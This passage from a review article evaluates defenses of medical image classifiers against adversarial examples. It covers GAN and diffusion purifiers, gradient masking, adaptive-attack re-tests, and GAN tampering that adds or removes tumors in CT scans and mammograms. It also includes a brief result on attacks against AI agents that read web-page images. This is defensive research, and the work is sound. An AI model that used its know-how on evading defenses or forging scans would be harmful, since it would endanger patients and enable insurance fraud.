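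They also expected that hospitals and other users would not have to retrain their classifiers if the generator was good enough. This was nearly true for digits. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of clothing, a classifier trained on reconstructions correctly classified 91.5% of clean images at 200 steps, while one trained on the original images correctly classified only 83.7%. Clothing varies more than digits do, and the generator's errors evidently did more harm to a classifier that had not been trained on them. X-rays would probably pose the same problem.

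### A white-box score that is too high

The main tests used 10,000 images of digits and 10,000 of clothing, all 28 by 28 pixels. Each reconstruction used 200 steps from each of ten starting points. The table shows one classifier's accuracy under FGSM with a perturbation limit of 0.3. Each black-box entry is a range because the black-box attacks came from two substitute models.

| Test | White-box attack | Black-box attack |
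|---|---|---|
| Digits, no defense | 21.7% | 54.3–63.4% |
| Digits, Defense-GAN | 98.8% | 91.4–93.1% |
| Clothing, no defense | 10.2% | 36.5–51.3% |
| Clothing, Defense-GAN | 87.9% | 47.9–58.6% |

Without a defense, the white-box attack did more damage than the black-box attack, as expected from an attacker who knows more. With Defense-GAN, the black-box attack did more damage, lowering accuracy on clothing to 47.9%, compared with 87.9% under the white-box attack. But a white-box attacker can also train a substitute model, so the 87.9% figure overstates the classifier's robust accuracy, and the white-box attack must have missed many damaging perturbations.

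The likely reason is the search, because an attacker computing a gradient for the whole system has to trace the effect of each pixel through all 200 steps. Samangouei and colleagues considered this difficulty a strength of the method. However, a classifier can still have weaknesses when its gradient is hard to compute, as Zhao and colleagues found when gradient masking hid such weaknesses from PGD. Later re-tests of Defense-GAN focused on this point.

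The black-box results are more credible, and they depend heavily on the perturbation budget. With 400 steps, a second classifier kept 88.4% accuracy on clothing images at a budget of 0.1 but only 51.3% at 0.3. A budget of 0.3 is very large, and Samangouei and colleagues note that some of these images are hard even for a person to classify.

The comparison with adversarial training may also overstate Defense-GAN's advantage, because the adversarially trained version of the classifier in the table was trained only on FGSM examples, not on the stronger PGD examples that Mądry and colleagues used. It kept 65.1% accuracy on digits under white-box FGSM and 7.7% under the Carlini–Wagner attack.

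Samangouei and colleagues ran one test on larger images, classifying 64-by-64-pixel photographs of faces as male or female. One classifier was 96.5% accurate on unaltered faces. The Carlini–Wagner attack reduced its accuracy to 4.6% without the defense and 82.1% with it. This attack was also white-box, so the result has the same weakness.

Reconstructing one 28-by-28 image from ten starting points took about 0.68 seconds on a 2015-era graphics processor. Using one starting point took 0.54 seconds, a small difference because the processor ran the ten in parallel. The steps have to run one after another, and doubling their number doubled the time. This delay would hardly matter to a radiology department, but a 224-by-224 X-ray has 64 times as many pixels and would need a larger generator.

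### Reconstruction error as a detector

The search error can also be used to detect attacks without extra computation. If the generator's range lies close to clean images, an attacked image should be farther from it, so Samangouei and colleagues flagged any image whose squared distance ‖G(z*) − x‖² exceeded a threshold. Using more starting points improved this detector considerably, because a failed search on a clean image produces a large error and causes a false alarm.

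Small attacks were hard to detect without many false alarms, which is a serious limitation in medicine. An FGSM change of 0.3 adds at most 0.09 (0.3²) to the average squared error per pixel. Ma and colleagues defeated medical classifiers with changes of 1/255, which add at most 0.000015, about 5,900 times less. If a generator's reconstruction of a clean X-ray were typically off by 0.02 per pixel, its own squared error would be 0.0004, or 26 times what the attack adds. Ordinary differences between patients would then affect the alarm more than the attack would.

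### Removing the attack in one pass

Shen, Jin and colleagues (2017), in *APE-GAN*, replaced the search with a generator that takes the attacked image as its input and outputs a repaired one. They made FGSM copies of clean training images and trained the generator to recover the originals. Its loss is

L = 0.7 · L_mse + 0.3 · L_adv

L_mse is the average squared difference between the repaired image and the original. L_adv is high when the discriminator can distinguish repaired images from clean ones.

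APE-GAN takes much less computation than Defense-GAN. It needs one forward pass for each image, while Defense-GAN, with 200 steps from each of ten starting points, needs 2,000 forward passes through its generator and 2,000 backward passes. Shen and colleagues gave no running times.

The tradeoff for this speed is that APE-GAN learns what attacks look like from a single attack. Defense-GAN trains only on clean images, so its generator isn't fitted to any particular attack. The table shows the classifiers' error rates before and after APE-GAN repaired the images, though some rows use different classifiers.

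| Attack | Digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% → 1.2% | 9.9% → 10.3% | 22.9% → 24.0% |
| FGSM, as in training | 96.3% → 2.8% | 77.8% → 26.4% | 72.9% → 40.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 version | 100% → 1.5% | 100% → 30.5% | 99.7% → 26.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ0 version | 100% → 27.0% | 100% → 46.9% | 100% → 29.4% |
| JSMA | 97.8% → 38.6% | 94.1% → 38.3% | 98.7% → 45.0% |

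Accuracy on clean images fell very little. The generator also worked against the ℓ2 version of Carlini–Wagner, which spreads small changes over the image much as FGSM does. It did worse on digits and CIFAR-10 against the ℓ0 version and JSMA, which change as few pixels as they can but may change those pixels a lot. Adversarial patches, which worked on all three of Finlayson and colleagues' medical models, also concentrate large changes in a small area, so APE-GAN's results against FGSM are weak evidence that it would stop them.

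The defense also performed worse against FGSM changes larger than those used in training. The generator for digits was trained at a budget of 0.3, and its error rate rose from 2.8% at that budget to 21.0% at 0.4. On CIFAR-10, doubling the budget from the training value of 0.1 raised the error rate from 26.4% to 45.2%.

Shen and colleagues suggested combining APE-GAN with adversarial training, but the results were mixed. Against a two-step version of FGSM with a step size of 0.1, an adversarially trained digit classifier was wrong 32.0% of the time, and adding APE-GAN cut this to 1.9%. Against single-step FGSM on CIFAR-10, however, adding APE-GAN to an adversarially trained classifier raised its error from 12.2% to 23.7%. APE-GAN seems to have removed details that the classifier could already use safely.

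Shen and colleagues describe these attacks as white-box, but the attacks targeted the classifier without the generator. An attacker who knew about APE-GAN could treat the generator and classifier as one network and compute a gradient through both. Samangouei and colleagues point out that computing this gradient is easy when a generator is followed by a classifier, and that only the search step in their own defense makes it difficult.

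### Tests on medical images

The most direct medical evidence for a GAN purifier comes from *Purifying medical images with generative adversarial networks* by Zhang, Weng and colleagues (October 2026). They compared their AdvPurify-GAN with existing adversarial training and purification methods on multiple datasets, and report favorable performance under standard attacks.

The restriction to standard attacks matters because Defense-GAN also did well against them when the attacker made poor use of the defense's details. Stanly, Selvaraj and Paul (2026), in *HQMSGAN*, list vulnerability to adaptive attacks among the main problems of AdvPurify-GAN. They add that its performance depends strongly on the developer's choice of settings and that it has difficulty generalizing across two- and three-dimensional images.

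Other medical purifiers help show how much reconstruction can do without a GAN. Most use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into fewer numbers and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on clean images should rebuild clean ones well and remove some of the adversarial perturbation from attacked images.

Ashraf, Siddiqi and Farooq (2024), in *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning*, tested an autoencoder defense on chest X-rays of children aged one to five. Three classifiers labeled the X-rays as normal, bacterial pneumonia or viral pneumonia. They trained the autoencoder on 3,000 clean X-rays and tested it against FGSM and PGD attacks at five perturbation budgets from 0.001 to 0.4.

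| X-rays | VGG19 | VGG16 | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 86% | 82.6% |
| Attacked | 31–38% | 30–37% | 28–37% |
| Attacked, then reconstructed | 42–49% | 41–46% | 31–46% |

The largest gain was 16 percentage points, and in one case the autoencoder lowered accuracy by four. Guessing among three equally common classes would be right 33% of the time, so even the best result, 49%, would be of no use to a doctor. Ashraf and colleagues did not report how the classifiers did on reconstructed clean X-rays.

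There are also signs that the attack did not cause the whole drop. Under FGSM, VGG19 scored 38% at a budget of 0.001 and 37% at a budget 400 times larger, 0.4. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one gray level, and saving the image as an 8-bit file would usually round it away. Another table in the article gives the classifiers' average recall on clean X-rays, weighted by the size of the three classes, as 33% to 38%. Recall weighted this way always equals accuracy, so the table contradicts the 83% to 86% reported elsewhere. An error in preparing or scoring the images could explain both oddities, and the study is weak evidence about autoencoders either way.

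In *Robustification of Segmentation Models Against Adversarial Perturbations In Medical Imaging*, Park, Bayat and colleagues (2020) protected models that outline structures in brain MRI scans. They cut 35 scan volumes into two-dimensional slices and attacked three segmentation models with DAG, an attack designed for such models. In their defense, a detector rejects suspicious slices, and a second network, the reformer, moves the accepted ones closer to clean images before segmentation.

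The detector works on frequencies instead of pixels. A Fourier transform rewrites a slice as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves describe smooth tissue, and high-frequency waves describe edges. Park and colleagues observed that the attack strengthened the high-frequency waves and blurred the regular patterns. They trained a U-Net to reconstruct the frequencies of clean slices and flagged slices that the network reconstructed badly. The table gives the average AUC over the three segmentation models, on a test set in which half the slices were attacked.

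| Detector | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder on pixels | 56.4% |
| U-Net on pixels | 91.5% |
| U-Net on frequencies, standard order | 53.2% |
| U-Net on frequencies, slow waves moved to the center | 98.1% |

The U-Net beat the autoencoder by 35 points on the same pixels, so the first gain came from a more capable network. In the last two rows, moving the low frequencies to the center took the detector from near chance to near perfection, even though it only rearranges the numbers. This result depends so much on how the input is arranged that it may not carry over to other scanners or attacks, and Park and colleagues tested only DAG. The comparison is still useful to a developer considering a GAN, because a reconstruction network trained without a discriminator separated these attacks very well.

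### What the discriminator contributes

An autoencoder can reconstruct images without a discriminator, so a GAN's extra training needs a justification. *PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the discriminator helps by removing it from the purifier. The purifier still stopped most attacks, but its images were noticeably blurry and the classifier became less accurate on clean data, a drop the paper describes without figures. The experiment also addressed a different threat, in which an attacker poisons 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images so that the trained classifier makes a chosen mistake.

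The squared-error loss causes the blur. Suppose that a pixel at the edge of a rib is black (0) in half of all similar X-rays and white (1) in the other half, and the compressed image doesn't record which. If the network outputs 0 or 1, its average squared error is 0.5. If it outputs gray (0.5), the error is 0.25. Minimizing squared error therefore favors gray edges, which real X-rays don't have. A discriminator can classify them as fake and push the generator toward sharp edges. A sharp edge may be in the wrong place, though, and the same pressure could make a generator add or remove a lesion.

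PureVQ-GAN defends against attacks mainly by compressing each image so much that very little room is left for an adversarial perturbation. An encoder turns each 32-by-32 image into an 8-by-8 grid of vectors and replaces each vector with the nearest of 512 entries in a learned codebook. A decoder then rebuilds the image from those entries. Choosing one of 512 entries takes 9 bits, so the grid takes 576 bits, compared with 24,576 for the original color image.

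Rounding to a codebook can remove a small change completely. Suppose two neighboring entries are 0.2 and 0.6. Moving a value from 0.25 to 0.30 has no effect, because both round to 0.2. But if an attack moves a value from 0.39 to 0.41, the rounded value jumps from 0.2 to 0.6, a larger change than the attacker made. Branch and colleagues argue that attackers cannot control the choice of entries precisely. They found that even 64 entries brought the success of poisoning close to zero, while larger codebooks mainly improved the images. In a medical purifier, a small codebook might have no entry for a faint nodule.

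Stanly and colleagues built a purifier with three discriminators. The discriminators judged each image at 28 by 28, 14 by 14 and 7 by 7 pixels, and accuracy was best with all three. Part of the generator was a simulated quantum circuit with four to eight qubits. On handwritten digits with a perturbation budget of 0.3, purification raised average accuracy from 84.9% to 86.6% under FGSM and from 69.4% to 71.9% under PGD. These gains are small, and the attacks appear to have been weak, since FGSM with the same budget had reduced the accuracy of Samangouei and colleagues' undefended digit classifiers to between 2% and 33%. The results do not apply directly to medical images, which are far larger than 28 by 28 pixels.

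### Diffusion models as purifiers

Most recent purifiers use diffusion models instead of GANs, as Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *AMRM-Pure*. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced the approach as DiffPure in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. They add a small amount of random noise to the incoming image, then use a diffusion model to remove the noise step by step, aiming to remove the attack with it. They reported better results than earlier purifiers and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and photographs of faces, often by a large margin.

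After t noising steps, the image is

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · n

Here n is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 toward 0 as t grows. In one common schedule of 1,000 steps, ᾱ_t is about 0.90 after 100 steps, so the image keeps about 95% of its contrast and the added noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. An attack that changed each pixel by 0.015 is then much smaller than the typical noise in a single pixel.

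The noise does not cancel the attack, however, because small aligned changes add up. For the linear classifier from the beginning, with 50,176 weights of size 0.01, the attack still shifts the score by about 7, while the noise typically shifts it by about 0.7. The denoising steps therefore have to remove the attack. They rebuild structures that the model learned from clean images, which don't include a faint pattern aligned with some classifier's weights and may not include a small lesion.

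The defender must therefore add enough noise to remove the perturbation, but not so much that the purified image no longer resembles the input, as *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) explains. Some researchers keep the result close to the incoming image by using that image to guide the denoising, but it contains the attack. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) analyzes the accuracy that diffusion purifiers lose and proposes a purifier without diffusion.

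Diffusion is a practical option for hospitals that cannot share their data. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) contrasts methods like Defense-GAN, which need a dataset for training, with diffusion methods, which can work without the original training data. These diffusion methods still need a suitable pretrained model. In *MedFedPure*, Karami, Nemati and colleagues (2025) trained their own diffusion model for brain scans.

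MedFedPure is designed for federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model by exchanging weight updates instead of patients' images. The researchers simulated ten hospitals using Br35H, a set of 3,000 brain MRI scans labeled as tumor or healthy. An autoencoder first reconstructs each scan, and those with the largest reconstruction errors go to a diffusion model, which purifies scans with higher errors more strongly. A combination of three ResNet-18 networks then classifies each scan.

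MedFedPure classified 87.33% of scans correctly under a seven-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.015, or about four gray levels. pFedDef, a federated system with adversarial training, classified 49.50% correctly, about the same as a coin toss. On clean scans, MedFedPure scored 97.67% and pFedDef scored 98.33%, so the purifier reduced accuracy only slightly.

It is less clear that purification produced the gain. The autoencoder sends the 18% of scans with the largest errors for purification. If Karami and colleagues ranked the attacked test scans separately from the clean ones, purification changed at most 18% of the attacked scans, too few to account for a gain of 38 points. They did not test the system without its purifier. The ranking would also be awkward in a hospital, because it selects 18% of scans even when none have been attacked.

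Karami and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work. Their CIFAR-10 results need checking because accuracy under attack is 69.13% in the text but 51.43% in the corresponding table.

AdvPurify-GAN is new in using a GAN for adversarial purification of medical images. Zhang and colleagues described it as the first use of adversarial purification in medical image analysis, but MedFedPure appeared a year earlier, and *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* had already cited a test of DiffPure on images of metastatic tissue.

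The next table lists the GAN purifiers alongside the medical ones, but their tasks and attacks differ too much to rank them.

| Method | Images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense-GAN (Samangouei and colleagues) | Digits | 98.6% | 92.1% (black-box FGSM, 0.3) | 0.68 seconds |
| APE-GAN (Shen and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 89.7% | 73.6% (FGSM, 0.1) | One pass, no time given |
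| Autoencoder (Ashraf and colleagues) | Chest X-rays | Not reported | 31–49% (FGSM and PGD) | One pass, no time given |
| MedFedPure (Karami and colleagues) | Brain MRI | 97.7% | 87.3% (PGD, 0.015) | Many passes, no time given |

Branch and colleagues made a fairer comparison between a GAN and a diffusion model by running both on the same poisoned CIFAR-10 data. The table covers three poisoning methods, and each cell gives the attack's success rate followed by accuracy on clean images.

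| Purifier | Gradient Matching | Narcissus | Bullseye Polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% / 94.8% | 44.0% / 94.9% | 46.0% / 89.8% |
| JPEG compression | 0% / 90.0% | 1.8% / 92.9% | 0% / 90.4% |
| Diffusion | 0% / 90.9% | 1.6% / 91.0% | 0% / 91.5% |
| PureVQ-GAN | 0% / 92.8% | 1.6% / 94.6% | 0% / 91.4% |

The GAN and the diffusion model stopped the attacks equally well, and the GAN kept more accuracy on clean images in two of the three tests. JPEG compression stopped the attacks almost as well. These attacks were evidently not hard to remove, so the table is better evidence of how well each purifier preserves an image than of how strong an attack it can withstand.

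Branch and colleagues also report that PureVQ-GAN was more than 50 times faster than purifiers that need hundreds of steps per image. This advantage applies to GANs that work in one pass, but not to Defense-GAN, which takes 200 steps and has no such lead over diffusion. Karami and colleagues say that MedFedPure's diffusion stage must become more efficient before hospitals can use it in real time, and they suggest GAN-based purification as a possible replacement.

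## Tests in which the attacker knows the defense

Most medical results so far come from attacks designed against the diagnostic model alone, ignoring any defense. A defense can pass such a test and still fail against an attacker who plans for it. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) measured the difference for AI agents that read images of online shop pages. When the defense compressed each image as a JPEG, robust accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about the compression and 8.3% against one who did. When the defense added random noise, the figures were 39.6% and 12.1%. The test covered only 60 pages and gave the informed attacker three attempts at each, but both gaps are too large to be due to chance.

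### How a defense can hide a weakness

The usual explanation is gradient masking: the defense makes the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the weakness behind it.

Suppose a model reads a single number x and reports disease when x is at least 0.55. A healthy patient has x = 0.54, so an attacker with a budget of 0.02 can cause a wrong diagnosis by raising x to 0.56. A developer then adds a defense that rounds x to the nearest tenth. This rounds 0.56 to 0.6, so the model still reports disease. The defended model gives the same diagnosis as the undefended one for every input. But a tiny change to 0.54 leaves the rounded value at 0.5, so the gradient is zero and FGSM doesn't change x. A developer who tested only with FGSM would conclude that rounding had worked.

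Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, 2018) traced obfuscated gradients to operations such as rounding, random steps that change the gradient on every run, and long computations in which the gradient shrinks toward zero or grows out of control. Defense-GAN's search for the nearest generated image is one such long computation. Diffusion purifiers have both long computations and random steps.

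An attacker with full knowledge of the defense should do at least as well as one with less, many small steps should beat one large step, and an attack with no limit on its size should always succeed. Results that break any of these rules are a warning sign of gradient masking, and Defense-GAN's original results on clothing images break the first. However, *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presented a counterexample to the idea that passing these checks rules out gradient masking.

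### Re-tests of published defenses

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses whose designers had claimed white-box robustness at a 2018 machine learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the team defeated six of those completely. The seventh, Defense-GAN, kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits.

That figure is an upper limit on Defense-GAN's robustness in this test, because a better attack could only lower it. Athalye and colleagues put the accuracy of the defense's underlying principle at 0% and attributed the difference to imperfections that made the theoretically best attack fail in practice. The principle fails because, as in the two-dimensional example, projection cannot remove a change that lies within the generator's range. Adversarial training with PGD, by contrast, showed no sign of masking and kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

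Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested thirteen published defenses in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) and circumvented all of them, although the designers had tried to evaluate them with adaptive attacks. Levy, Amit and colleagues found in *The Security of Deep Learning Defenses in Medical Imaging* (2024) that an attacker who knew the defense could evade five advanced defenses, none of them described as a GAN. The team recommended securing the surrounding computer systems and using digital signatures instead.

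### What a real attacker is likely to know

Developers can fairly object that few real attackers would know this much. A clinic committing fraud would not normally have the weights of an insurer's model, let alone know how the model is defended.

In *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2021) measured how much less effective attacks are when the attacker knows less about the model. They used 88,702 retinal photographs, 112,120 chest X-rays and 327,680 small images of lymph node tissue. The attacker could not query the target model and had to compute FGSM and PGD examples on a substitute. They limited the perturbation to about 2.5 gray levels to keep it visually subtle. The table gives the diagnostic AUC of models trained from random starting weights, averaged over the two attacks and two network designs.

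| Attacker's substitute model | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same design, same training images | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same design, other patients | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Different design, same training images | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different design, other patients | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Different design, half as many other patients | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

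Attacks were much weaker when the attacker knew little about the target model. On retinal photographs, an attacker with a substitute model of a different design and a small set of other patients' images lowered the AUC only from 0.86 to 0.80. But developers of medical models often start with a network already trained on ImageNet instead of random weights. When both the target and the substitute started this way, the retinal AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.24 even though the designs differed. With the same design it fell to 0.00, meaning the model ranked every diseased eye as healthier than every healthy one. Pretraining also helped the attacker on chest X-rays, but not on lymph node tissue.

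Finlayson and colleagues' black-box attacks benefited from pretraining, and the attacker's model had the same design and training data as the target. Their figures for retinal photographs and chest X-rays therefore probably overstate the risk to a model built from private data.

Bortsova and colleagues recommend that developers withhold design details and avoid standard components, but only in addition to explicit defenses. They studied attackers' knowledge of the model, and their target models had no defense, so the table doesn't show how much keeping a purifier or detector secret would help. Secrecy also fails against insiders, and Bortsova and colleagues point out that some people with a financial motive already work in the health care system. Once a design has leaked, it can't be made secret again. A hospital therefore has reason to want to know both the accuracy to expect against a likely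 attacker and the accuracy that would remain if the attacker learned everything.

### Medical Aegis

In *Medical Aegis*, Yao, He and Zhou (2021) designed a defense specifically for informed attackers. It isn't a GAN, but its detectors resemble those of Yin and colleagues. Each diagnosis has its own detector, which is attacked with PGD during training.

The system first compresses the image as a JPEG, which removes fine detail. The diagnostic network then classifies it, and the detector for the predicted diagnosis examines the network's internal features at four depths. Yao and colleagues included early layers because attackers have trouble controlling them. An attack with a budget of 4/256 could raise the average feature value by 481% in the second-to-last layer, but by only 7% in the first layer they measured. Light JPEG compression cut these figures to 199% and 0.3%.

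They tested the system on 3,663 retinal photographs and 5,863 chest X-rays, with perturbation budgets of up to 16/256. One informed attack imitated the internal features of clean images. On retinal photographs, it reduced the AUC of the kernel density detector to between 46% and 58%, about the same as guessing. Ma and colleagues had measured an AUC of 100% against attackers who ignored the detector.

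Medical Aegis did much better. When the attacker had the detector's weights and targeted its score directly, the detector's AUC ranged from 98.7% to 100% across both datasets and two network designs. Without the compression step, the AUC was between 90% and 93%. In one of the networks, compression lowered the diagnostic AUC on clean retinal photographs only from 99.7% to 99.6%.

A conventional Carlini–Wagner attack, which did not target the detector, lowered the AUC on retinal photographs to 92.3%, below the figure for any of the informed attacks. This is odd, because an attacker who knows more should do at least as well. Yao and colleagues suspect that the detector had overfitted to adaptive attacks. Alternatively, their informed attacks may have been weaker than they could have been. The two kinds of attack limited the change to the image in different ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

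Yao and colleagues ran all these tests on their own system, Medical Aegis. Levy and colleagues later tested five defenses, but Medical Aegis was probably not one of them. They wrote that no earlier study had considered an attacker who adapts to the defense, although the Medical Aegis study had.

### Diffusion purifiers under re-evaluation

Diffusion purification has lost much of its reported robustness as tests have improved, but it retains some in the main ones. Early evaluations approximated the gradient because computing it exactly requires backpropagating through every denoising step, which takes more memory than most researchers have.

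Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, found a way to compute the exact gradient that uses less memory but takes more time. They applied it to DiffPure, Nie and colleagues' purifier, using 510 CIFAR-10 images and a budget of 8/255. The table compares their result with those of weaker tests.

| How the test obtained the gradient | Accuracy under attack |
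|---|---|
| As if the purifier left each image unchanged | 86.1% |
| Approximately, in the original DiffPure study | 70.6% |
| Approximately, with a later method | 61.6% |
| Exactly | 42.8% |

The defense is the same in every row, but its apparent robustness falls by nearly half from the first row to the last. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) had already reported 45.8% with exact gradients. On the larger ImageNet photographs, with a budget of 4/255, Du and colleagues measured 22% for one classifier, compared with 40.9% in the original study. A related purifier based on another kind of generative model fell further, from 54.9% to 6.1% on CIFAR-10.

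An accuracy of 42.8% is slightly below what Mądry and colleagues achieved on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training in 2017, and well below the 66.1% that Gowal and colleagues reached in 2021. These tests used different networks and images, so the ranking is rough. There is also no common test for ranking diffusion against Defense-GAN, whose 55% came from classifying handwritten digits, a much easier task.

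Much of the purifiers' remaining robustness seems to come from randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) introduced a test in which the attacker also knows every random number the purifier will use, and concluded that these purifiers evade attacks more than they remove them. Accuracy fell to 16.8% in this test, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025). *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) supports the 2024 paper's conclusion with maps of the purifiers' responses, which show that purification often smooths a perturbation but rarely restores the original input.

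No real attacker could predict the random numbers, so the 16.8% figure helps explain how the defense works but doesn't predict how well it would perform in practice. An attacker can exploit randomness more simply by submitting the same image repeatedly. If a purifier gives the right answer for an attacked scan 90% of the time, the chance that it does so ten times in a row is only 35%. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu) reports that diffusion purification collapses once a test accounts for randomness and repeated submission. An insurer could reduce this risk by refusing duplicates, or by purifying each image many times and combining the answers. Du and colleagues combined the answers from 50 purifications per image. Accuracy on clean images rose from 89.0% to 93.3%, but accuracy under attack fell from 45.7% to 42.8%.

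In another experiment by Du and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier kept 35.5% accuracy under attack when its diffusion purifier was trained on CIFAR-10, but only 7.7% when the purifier was trained on photographs of food. If a hospital that lacks training images borrows a purifier trained on everyday photographs, it might protect X-rays just as poorly, though Du and colleagues tested no medical images.

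Weak tests remain in use in 2026. *NADD* (2026), which introduced a purifier in January, tested it with attacks that average over 20 random draws, but used the approximation in the first row of the table to compare it with earlier purifiers. In July, Dou and colleagues warned that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defenses because of masked gradients. Weak tests persist partly because stronger ones take so much computing time. In *Keep It Real* (2025), even a limited attack on a purifier with nine diffusion steps occupied two data-center graphics processors for two days.

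### What a credible test includes

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) set out principles and a checklist for testing defenses. Bortsova and colleagues condensed this guidance for medical researchers.

The attack has to target the whole system a hospital would run, including any purifier or detector, in its final form. This is easy to get wrong when the defense runs a search for each input, as Defense-GAN does. *TARO* (2026) explains that a test which treats the search's gradients as constants leaves out part of each pixel's effect, so it is not a true white-box test.

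If the defense draws random numbers when it processes an image, the test should average over many draws. Du and colleagues scored a diffusion purifier three times on the same 60 images. The results ranged from 48.3% to 58.3% with one purification per image, and from 55.0% to 58.3% with 50. Counting an attack as successful if any one draw gives a wrong answer makes the attack look stronger than it is.

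A test must use several kinds of attack because each can miss weaknesses that another finds. These include single-step and iterative gradient attacks, attacks that search for the smallest change that causes an error, and attacks that use only the model's outputs. The test must also report accuracy on clean images, because a system could avoid misdiagnosing attacked scans by rejecting every scan. With medical data, all images or heartbeats from one patient must go into either the training set or the test set, not both.

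The next table applies these conditions to the GAN studies on health data. Averaging over randomness is unnecessary where the tested network always gives the same output for the same input.

| Study | Whole final system attacked | Randomness averaged | Several attack families | Clean accuracy reported | Patients separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, ECG-Adv-GAN | No | Not needed | No | Yes | In one of two tests |
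| Hossain and colleagues, ECG-ATK-GAN | Not described | Not needed | Yes | Yes | Not described |
| Lockshin and colleagues, tissue | No | Not needed | Two attacks | Yes | Unclear |
| Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, X-rays and retinas | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Dang and colleagues, angiograms | No | Not needed | No | Yes | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues, AdvPurify-GAN | Unclear | Unclear | "Standard attacks" | Unclear | Unclear |

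None of these studies clearly meets the first condition, so there is no reliable figure for how well a medical GAN defense performs against an informed attacker. For some of them, the missing test would have taken little extra work. ECG-ATK-GAN trained in four hours on one graphics processor, and its designers could have rerun the six attacks they already had on the finished network.

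## Tampered scans tested on models, radiologists and forgery detectors

The tests described so far limited attackers to changes too small to alter what an image shows. An attacker who can repaint part of a scan doesn't need to find a weakness in the diagnostic model. Suppose a GAN adds a convincing tumor to a healthy woman's mammogram. A model that classifies the image correctly would report a cancer she doesn't have. Robustness to small perturbations doesn't prevent this error, and a more accurate model would report the false tumor more reliably.

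Tampering also makes an attack harder for a radiologist to catch. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, point out that radiologists can often catch attacks that use faint noise, such as those AdvGAN produces, because the model's diagnosis doesn't match the visible tissue. In a tampered scan, the diagnosis matches the tissue the radiologist sees.

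Purification offers little protection for a similar reason. A purifier's clean training images include real tumors, so a scan with a convincing false tumor already resembles them, and the tumor would probably remain after projection. A developer could train the purifier only on scans of healthy patients, but it would then tend to erase real tumors too.

Removed tumors are even harder to recover. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated the best-known tampering method on lung scans. The method cuts out a small cube of the scan and blanks its center, and a generator then fills the gap to match the surrounding tissue. The generator never receives the blanked voxels (three-dimensional pixels), so two patients with the same surrounding tissue would get much the same filling, even if only one had a tumor. Some original values may survive where the software blends the cube back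 into the scan, but a purifier would have almost nothing to rebuild the tumor from. The purifier might even help the attacker by smoothing away traces that a forgery detector needs, though this is an inference and not a tested result.

### Mammograms with cancer added or removed

Zhou and colleagues used 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women screened at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center between 2007 and 2014. Biopsies had confirmed cancer in 366. The other 918 had negative results, including benign findings, and remained negative for at least a year. The team trained a diagnostic model on mammograms from 80% of the patients and kept 10% for validation and 10% for testing.

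They also trained two generators, one to add cancerous tissue to negative mammograms and one to remove it from positive ones. Each generator G minimizes this loss:

L = −D(G(x)) + ‖G(x) − x‖² / ‖x‖²

The discriminator's score D is high when the altered image looks like a real one of the opposite diagnosis. The second term penalizes changes relative to the squared pixel values of the whole image, so a small lesion adds little to the loss. In an image of uniform brightness, doubling 1% of the pixels would add 0.01. Unlike a perturbation budget, this penalty doesn't limit how far any one pixel can change.

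The table gives the results at 1,728 by 1,408 pixels. The last column includes only images that the model had classified correctly before tampering.

| Original image | Correct before tampering | Diagnosis changed by tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 44 of 74 (59.5%) | 42 of 44 (95.5%) |
| Negative | 319 of 364 (87.6%) | 209 of 319 (65.5%) |
| Total | 363 of 438 (82.9%) | 251 of 363 (69.1%) |

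At 1,024 by 832 pixels, tampering changed almost the same share, 240 of 346. Removing a cancer worked more often than adding one, perhaps because the model already tended to give negative answers, having missed 30 of the 74 real cancers.

To speed up training, Zhou and colleagues started the discriminator from the weights of the diagnostic model, which an outside attacker would probably not have. The generators therefore learned partly from the model they were meant to fool. This advantage may explain why the model separated fake cancer images from fake cancer-free ones with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.82 for real images. The team suggests that attackers could train on mammograms from elsewhere but did not test this.

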